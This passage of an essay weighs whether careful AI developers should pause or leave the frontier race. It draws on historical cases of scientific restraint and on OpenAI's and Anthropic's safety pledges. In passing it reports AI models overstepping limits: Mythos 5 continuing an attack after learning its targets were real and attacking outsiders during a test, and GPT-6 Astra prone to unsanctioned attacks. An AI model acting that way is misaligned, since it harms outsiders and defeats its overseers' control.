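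Mowshowitz also questions whether SURA damages Plan C. He accepts that it would if everyone followed it to the letter, since only careless developers would be left. But he thinks that in practice only a few people and perhaps one company would respond, and he tentatively expects moderate versions to help both plans. If he is right, the campaign would look better in every row of the table. He concedes what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is unlikely enough that much of humanity's chance lies in Plan C.

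### A stop that can end

For years, people arguing about pausing AI have answered the wrong proposal. Alexander satirised this in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker proposes that America and China pause together, and the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead if America paused alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of a similar mistake, since SURA has no plan for what happens if nobody follows.

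Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposes that a frontier developer announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If its pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training. This pause would have very different drawbacks from leaving the field permanently.

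For the developer in the first row of the earlier table, the total risk from staying is 22%. Suppose that a pause everyone joined would bring it down to 10%. If the developer left permanently and its rivals' risk otherwise stayed at 30%, leaving would reduce the total risk only if the chance of everyone joining were above 40%. If it instead stopped for a few months and, when nobody followed, returned with a 35% chance of being first, the total risk after the failed attempt would be 23%. The attempt would therefore be worthwhile if the chance of everyone joining were above about 8%.

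Alexander's second choice, after a pause that includes governments, is for the careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves. He might reasonably ask why a company shouldn't just promise to stop if the others do. Irving thinks such promises aren't always easier to get than an actual pause. A company that makes one must later decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have met the condition, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on evidence like that. A company that pauses first can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is simpler than negotiating a definition that suits everyone, and refine it later with others.

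The obvious weakness is that rivals can just wait if they know the pause will end unless they join. 80,000 Hours notes that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers, which is why none of them wants to go first. A developer that uses up its lead in 2026 also won't have it later, when a few months of extra safety work might be more useful. Neither objection is strong against a short pause. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, so a leading company can evidently survive a brief pause. But a few weeks is probably too short to persuade anybody else to stop.

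### Which side is the careful one

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C for a different reason. He compares it with the openly nationalistic argument that America must build powerful AI before its enemies do. Alexander's version is much gentler in tone, but Buterin thinks the two are the same in practice, because in both a group that considers itself good speeds up a dangerous technology to stay ahead of people it considers bad.

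Buterin argues against Alexander using one of Alexander's own old essays, which argued that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right. Reasoned debate is such a method because the truth gives one side an advantage, while violence works equally well for either side. A race to build superintelligence is more like violence, since being first doesn't make a developer's values good. Buterin suspects that in a typical conflict both sides have about equal reason to think they are right.

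This objection weakens the calculation that favours staying more than it first appears to. Suppose three equally matched developers each put their own risk at 10% and their rivals' at 30%. Each concludes that staying keeps the total risk at about 23% and that leaving would raise it to 30%, so they all stay, but their estimates can't all be right. If the true risk is 30% for each of them, none is making the race safer by staying, and together they add to the pressure that makes it dangerous.

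A developer could cite measurements as evidence that it is careful. In Gray Swan's cheating tests, OpenAI had the best result, although Anthropic is the company best known for stressing safety. So reputation is a poor guide to *q* or to either risk, and developers can't be ranked by any single test on how safely they would handle a system that doesn't exist yet.

Alexander replied that he had always put bargaining first, but he rejects the idea that people should press the better side to surrender after bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through an election. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like universal nuclear disarmament but doesn't think one country should disarm alone, and he stays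 on Twitter because he doesn't want to leave it to bad people.

Ben Pace answers with two comparisons. In the first, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arms itself to do so before them, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that defeated the cartels should then reward the militia or arrest it too. In the second, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the safety company's people are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or should quit and condemn both companies.

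These analogies differ partly in who the advice is for. The Mexican government has the power to stop both militias, and Alexander would be delighted if a government stopped every AI company. But he is asking what a careful developer should do when no government will. Pace's doomsday company is the better test because the advice in that analogy is for an employee.

Alexander's comparisons also suit someone who thinks the careful winner's system would probably be safe, while Pace's suit someone who thinks it would probably be a catastrophe. If Ukraine wins, Ukrainians are safer, and the weapons it used don't threaten to destroy the country by themselves. If the second company completes its doomsday device, the device endangers everyone, however decent the staff are. Even the nuclear comparison only partly fits, because a country can keep a missile in its silo for decades to deter an attack,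 but a developer exposes outsiders to risk while it is still building and testing its system.

### How much a short lead is worth

The main disagreement is about whether a careful developer with a lead of six months or a year could make a superintelligent system much safer than its rivals would. If so, there is a serious case for keeping such developers in the race when no agreement is possible. Otherwise, a careful developer's system would be only slightly less risky than a careless one's, and even a modest effect on rivals or governments would justify leaving the race.

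Developers could test part of this now by picking a serious known fault, such as the way Mythos 5 continued an attack after learning that its targets were real, and trying to remove it within six months. Independent testers would then check whether the fault came back in the next, more capable model. Repeated success should make critics like Habryka more hopeful about Plan C, and repeated failure should worry Alexander. The evidence so far is slight. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, AISI found GPT-6 Astra more prone to unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models, but two months is a short time and this was only one kind of misconduct. Even a successful test would be weaker evidence for systems that are better than people at hiding their faults.

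Plan C also requires the leading companies to stop racing when they have most to gain by continuing. People can judge how likely a developer is to stop partly by whether it has already given up a valuable lead for safety or dropped its promises under pressure.

The chance that rivals would also stop is the least known number. Nobody can learn it from a model, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing the same level of danger will either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. A limited stop by one leading company would provide the first direct evidence, if it lasted long enough for competitors to respond and the company published its terms for resuming.

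## Scientists who refrained: cases from physics and biology

Scientists in other fields have tried to stop their work, or to persuade rivals to stop, without knowing whether others would do the same. Physicists withheld results that could lead to an atomic bomb, and biologists postponed experiments whose outcomes they couldn't predict. Their stakes and rivals differed from an AI company's, but in most of these cases we know what the rivals did next.

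### The fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939 he learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a bomb might be possible. Szilard tried to limit who read about this physics because he couldn't control what governments would do with it.

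Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the attempt from private papers and interviews. By mid-March, Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist there, disliked secrecy and first responded to the idea with "Nuts!", but he agreed to delay the papers because the other two people at the meeting wanted to. Then they heard that Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had just published the same finding. Nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per split.

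On 31 March, Szilard's circle telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. A group in Washington and two prominent British physicists agreed to cooperate, but Joliot refused within a week.

His team had several reasons for publishing. They believed in open science, and they expected copies to reach Germany anyway. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, so they doubted everyone would keep to it. If somebody else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly implied the secret was already out. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, gives only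 one apparent reason, a letter printed in an American journal. Weart's longer list is more believable because it draws on the team's own recollections.

Joliot relied partly on a version of the replacement excuse, because the French mistakenly thought that scientists everywhere were working on the question. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and that group had just offered to keep quiet.

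On 22 April the French, who alone had refused to withhold their results, published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper undid the other scientists' restraint by convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Szilard had more success the following year. By then, physicists in the warring countries had stopped publishing on fission, but those in America hadn't. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In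 June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards plutonium without seeing its importance. Colleagues protested, and within weeks journal editors had agreed, without government involvement, to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. MIRI's *New report* (2015) also credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can check this, since the German project might have failed for other reasons. The physicists withheld papers but carried on with the research, and Szilard had helped to get the American government involved. He and his colleagues slowed a rival while their own side went ahead, which is much closer to Alexander's Plan C than to refraining.

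### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb effort, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, calls him the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. The project tested its first bomb less than seven months later, and nothing suggests that his departure slowed the work.

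Rotblat was one scientist in a huge project, so it would be surprising if his leaving had changed the course of the Manhattan Project. His colleagues also didn't know why he had gone. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the chief of intelligence forbade him to discuss his reasons, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His case is therefore little evidence of what a public resignation could do. He had more influence after the war, when he campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss how to prevent nuclear war.

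Many of the scientists who stayed had also joined because of Germany, and that reason had now gone. When Rotblat asked why they stayed, they most often said they were curious whether their calculations were right. He told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that some had thought they might leave after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide.

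A company that builds dangerous AI only because a rival might build it first should therefore say now what it will do if the rival drops out, because by then its staff will probably have found other reasons to finish.

### Seven months without certain experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack was alarmed that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg decided not to pursue that line of work.

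Only Berg's group had stopped, and other scientists soon overtook it. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog genes in *E. coli*. Yi reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that Berg learned of the experiment only after they had finished it, and that his group lost the credit for being first because of it. But Berg's decision to stop was well known among biologists, and it seems to have helped prepare them for a wider halt.

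Berg led the call for a halt in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) warned that combining DNA from different organisms would create infectious material "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance", which is close to P2. The eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until they had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. One type gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked for an international meeting early the next year.

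Many biologists objected to the pause, but apparently everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended that the work resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of this research in America, issued guidelines in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the guidelines matched precautions to risk. The most dangerous work required airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

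The biologists still couldn't predict what every new organism would do, so they relied on containment. This resembles the second option in the revised P1, catching failures in time. The case also shows the risk of that option, because the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) mentions several things that made the halt easier to keep: the small size of the field, the prominence of the people calling for the halt, and scientists' fear that governments would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. The organisers had also kept the list of forbidden experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, which left biologists free to do almost everything else during the halt.

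Money was already a complication during the halt. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Grace says that companies always followed the NIH guidelines without being obliged to. Yi doubts that the rules controlled the technology effectively, and cites the race to clone the insulin gene. During that race, a University of California laboratory put the rat insulin gene into bacteria before officials had certified them for such work. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the experiment created no hazard, and that the researchers said they had destroyed the material once they noticed the error. One breach at a university doesn't refute Grace's claim about companies, but it happened within about a year of the guidelines,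 when scientists had a strong incentive to be first.

The feared dangers never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a research field can stop for seven months. Grace thinks it is unclear whether the field would have stayed stopped if the danger had been real and permanent, since many participants badly wanted to continue and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science. Berg doubted that the same method would work for disputes that involve commercial interests and entrenched opponents, as disputes over AI now do.

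### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants can inherit. In December 2015, after the editing tool CRISPR had made this look feasible, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to edit the genome this way to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The main technical problem was that scientists couldn't control all the damage CRISPR causes by cutting both strands of the DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that in embryos these cuts have caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome.

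Almost all scientists were keeping to the rule against starting pregnancies with edited embryos when, in 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Some scientists abroad had known of his plans, but nobody stopped him. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

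The rule survived afterwards. About 70 countries prohibit the practice, and no other team has announced a birth. It is hard to know how much of this is due to restraint, because for most of that time the tool was too crude for a sensible doctor to want to use.

Base editing, a newer technique, can alter a single letter of DNA, and Hunt describes two studies from 2026 that used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Undark (2026) counted three startups that hoped to edit embryos. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March, but by September its co-founder Cathy Tie was running another, Origin Genomics, described in Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026). A third company, Preventive, has backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman and is looking for a country with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. Its founder says it is still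 doing preclinical research.

In May 2025 three organisations that work on ordinary, non-heritable gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, and they repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue that there is no medical need for it, that its safety is unproven and that the ethical questions are still open. The lack of medical need helps to explain why so many scientists are willing to wait, since they and their patients lose little by waiting. Governments can also change their policies, as South Africa did when its research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after critics called for wider consultation. That consultation is now under way, according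 to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could count on containing them.

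Some of the 38, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. The 38 asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to pay for the work. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

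At follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which steps towards a mirror cell should also be off limits. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, because it could help produce drugs but would also bring a mirror cell much closer.

The scientists who wanted to prevent mirror bacteria thought that one was at least ten years away, so two years of restraint prove very little. But this is the clearest case of scientists trying to stop before anyone could build something dangerous or had a business that depended on it.

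### Where AI is similar

The table compares the four attempts at collective restraint with a halt to building more capable AI. It leaves out Rotblat's departure because he wasn't allowed to ask anyone to join him.

| | Who had to agree | Commercial stakes | How easily others could detect a breach | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Hopes of nuclear power | Easily, since a breach was a published paper | When publication was certain to be harmless |
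| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small research field | Low, but rising | With difficulty, until someone published | When scientists understood the hazards or could contain them |
| Heritable editing | Any capable laboratory and fertility clinic | Low until recently | With difficulty | In 2015, when it was safe and society agreed; in 2025, after ten years |
| Mirror bacteria | A few specialised laboratories | Low | Fairly easily, while it remains a long and expensive project | When there is compelling evidence of safety |
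| More capable AI | A few companies in two countries | Very high | Fairly easily for huge training runs, with difficulty for better algorithms | When developers can give an adequate specification |

AI development has some of the features that make collective restraint easier. There are few frontier developers, and the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But when there are few participants, each one can block an agreement, as Joliot's refusal showed. The argument for refraining would let developers proceed once they can adequately specify a system's behaviour. That condition is less practical than the one in 1974, when biologists knew they would meet within months to decide what to do next. For AI, nobody has set a date or chosen a body to judge whether a specification is adequate.

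The most obvious difference between the 1974 halt in recombinant DNA research and a halt in AI development is commercial. Berg's colleagues gave up two types of experiment for seven months, whereas an AI company would give up the next version of its main product. AI companies also have no single funder with as much power over them as the NIH had over biologists, although the 1974 halt worked before the NIH had made any rules.

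Whether scientists refrain also depends on how much they fear a rival. Biologists in 1974 might have lost a prize or a patent to a competitor, but they didn't expect that competitor to conquer them. The physicists working on fission feared conquest, so they hid their results and built faster. People who describe AI as a contest between America and China are likening it to fission, where scientists never stopped the work.

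### The trouble with famous examples

Five cases are a small sample. Even if scientists had kept to all five stops, a method that worked only 55% of the time would produce that record about one time in twenty. The number of cases also depends on how a case is defined. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two in which scientists called for a moratorium until they could meet to discuss the problem, and several other possible cases. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found no attempt at such self-policing between 1939 and 1974.

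People also remember these cases because they were dramatic. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea usually leaves no record, and neither does an appeal that everyone ignores, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the famous examples suggest. The five cases aren't independent tests either, because biologists in the 1970s had the atomic bomb in mind and later campaigners had Asilomar in mind. We also can't know how events in 1939 would have turned out if Joliot had been more cooperative.

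Stopping can change what competitors do, as it did in 1974 when eleven scientists persuaded a whole field to pause. But even a widely shared norm may not stop everyone, and He Jiankui ignored one. It is still unknown how often rivals would follow a company that stopped, and none of these cases involves an industry giving up its most profitable work while a feared competitor carried on.

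## What AI developers promised and what they did

OpenAI and Anthropic both entered the field saying they would make it safer, and both have promised to stop or hold back under certain conditions. Their conduct since is the most direct evidence of how a supposedly careful AI company behaves when caution would cost it money.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, combines the excuse that someone else would build AI anyway with the fear that a worse developer would get there first.

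That November, in another email that OpenAI has since published, he proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Researchers could still have built the technology without that consent. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would have held three of the five board seats.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with the aim of making AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the statement on launch day, and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same line from OpenAI's website. The copy now on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015) keeps the original date but leaves out "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also cut the word from its mission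 statement when it restructured as a for-profit. These edits are embarrassing, but they don't show that OpenAI became less careful.

OpenAI made the more important promise in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

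A careless rival could never trigger this promise, so the promise would not have prevented anyone from building such a system. At most, it would have removed one company from the race, which usually lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it had a strong reason to decide that none did, because the Charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge.

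OpenAI nevertheless presented the Charter clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles that didn't include the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival. The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear what OpenAI now thinks it owes a careful rival. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and OpenAI has kept competing with it. OpenAI could answer that success wasn't close enough or that Anthropic didn't share its values, and no outsider has the standing to overrule that judgment.

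Altman's new principles include something closer to a coordinated pause. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he doesn't say what would start one.

### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and they have been unusually explicit about why they build AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) admits that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, which is close to P2. The company still wanted to work with the largest models because it expected some of the worst problems to appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods to work only on large models. It also wanted to see how those methods changed with scale, and thought that if large models were very dangerous, people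 would need large models to prove it.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to found another company that builds and sells them. In 2023, however, researchers probably couldn't have got enough access any other way.

Anthropic recognised that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had already made one sacrifice to avoid this, by keeping the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research and beginning to release it only after the gap with public models had narrowed. But several of its founders had also worked out "scaling laws", which showed that models improve predictably as they get larger, and had led the training of GPT-3. That work probably gave companies as strong a reason to build bigger models as any other research.

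The same document states that if safety proved essentially unsolvable, people must not develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. It adds that the company should act as if this might be the situation until it has sufficient evidence to the contrary. Like the revised P1, this puts the burden of proof on those who claim that safety is solvable.

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it didn't discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all gain by moving faster, and he thought a company that claimed it would resist this needed to explain how. He also wanted to know why other laboratories would take notice of its safety work. His concern about incentives looks stronger every year, though Anthropic's record since then is partly encouraging on the question of other laboratories.

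Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) called the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Altman had started from almost the same premise in 2015. OpenAI's founders feared that Google would win, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI, later started xAI. Each new company made it slightly more likely that powerful AI would arrive whether or not the next one helped build it.

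### Promising not to build

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

This is the closest the industry has come to accepting P1. It covers building as well as release, with no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, so a company that wants to continue can choose a lenient threshold.

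Anthropic had made a more detailed promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace how the exceptions to this promise grew. The table adds the position in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

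| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | When it could carry on anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It lacks the safeguards for the next capability level | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | A rival has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it hasn't matched them | In every other case, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

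The main break came in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Anthropic reasoned that the public's safety depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended to the industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

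It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to either pause or break the promise, so nobody knows which it would have done.

### What remains of the duty to delay

An appendix to version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
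- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automation. The second test requires the pace of progress to have roughly doubled. If AI would otherwise have improved ninefold in a year, it must now improve about 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. The July revision also clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help.

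Neither duty to delay applies when some rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects. If four rivals each had an independent 70% chance of showing that their safeguards were strong, the chance that all four would do so would be only 24%. Similarly, Joliot's refusal alone undid the physicists' agreement in 1939.

If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but argues that its models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve.

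This is more honest than quietly ignoring a pledge, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul unless Anthropic sets its thresholds by how much it adds to the risk that others create.

### Whether Anthropic was right to change it

Anthropic (2026) attributed the February rewrite partly to a failure of measurement. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, and this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the stricter safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone; the research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

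Both facts could just as well support the opposite conclusion. Under the revised P1, a developer must not build its next model if it can't tell whether the model will be dangerous and couldn't stop a hostile government from stealing it. Anthropic did act on its uncertainty once, in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse without proof that they were necessary. It could manage that precaution, but it abandoned the promise when keeping it might have required a long halt.

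Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also thought that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report admitting to high risk probably won't be. And they thought that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

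They became more positive after looking closely. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The company kept its existing safeguards and added public risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have led to a very expensive pause.

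That last argument is good, but it also applies to the new commitments. Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has a clear lead, and a delay would be just as expensive. An outside judge is the better remedy. Anthropic seems to agree in principle, since it recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But its policy requires an outside review of its risk reports only when a model is highly capable and the company has cut important information from the public version, or when the trust asks for one.

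### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic dropped its pledge in the same month that it first had Mythos-class models, which it kept from the public until June. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. In a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that releasing the models immediately would have been much more profitable. He thinks that by waiting, the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months.

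This is the best example of costly restraint in either company's record, and it gave defenders time before such models became widely available. But Anthropic had already trained the models and was using them, so it had not refrained from building them. The AISI incident in July showed that Mythos 5 could attack outsiders during a test.

The delay did not necessarily slow the field either. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On that estimate, models this good at exploiting flaws would otherwise have arrived around November. The general release in June was still about five months early, even with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By building Mythos when it did, Anthropic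 may have brought the danger forward overall, despite the delay.

Companies can also learn the wrong lesson from holding back, because a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary makes the next one harder to defend, even if the next model is far more dangerous. Altman now thinks OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced, though he credits it with leading to the company's strategy of releasing models step by step.

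### Pacing without stopping

By September 2026 the Hugging Face break-in and the faster pace of AI research had persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods and its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
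- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

Altman and Musk endorsed the plan that month. It doesn't require anyone to stop training, and Amodei says so. The only step Anthropic took alone doesn't directly slow the company down, but it may still help, because evaluators inside each company would make progress harder to hide, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

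On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirement.

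None of the accord's four layers obliges a company to stop training, even if an auditor reports that its controls have failed. In that case, the directors should see that the controls are fixed. The accord is more practical than the Seoul commitments about who should check what, but much weaker about what happens when a check finds a problem.

By December, the new promises had not visibly slowed any developer. OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. These releases did not violate the accord or Amodei's plan, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether the promises delayed them.

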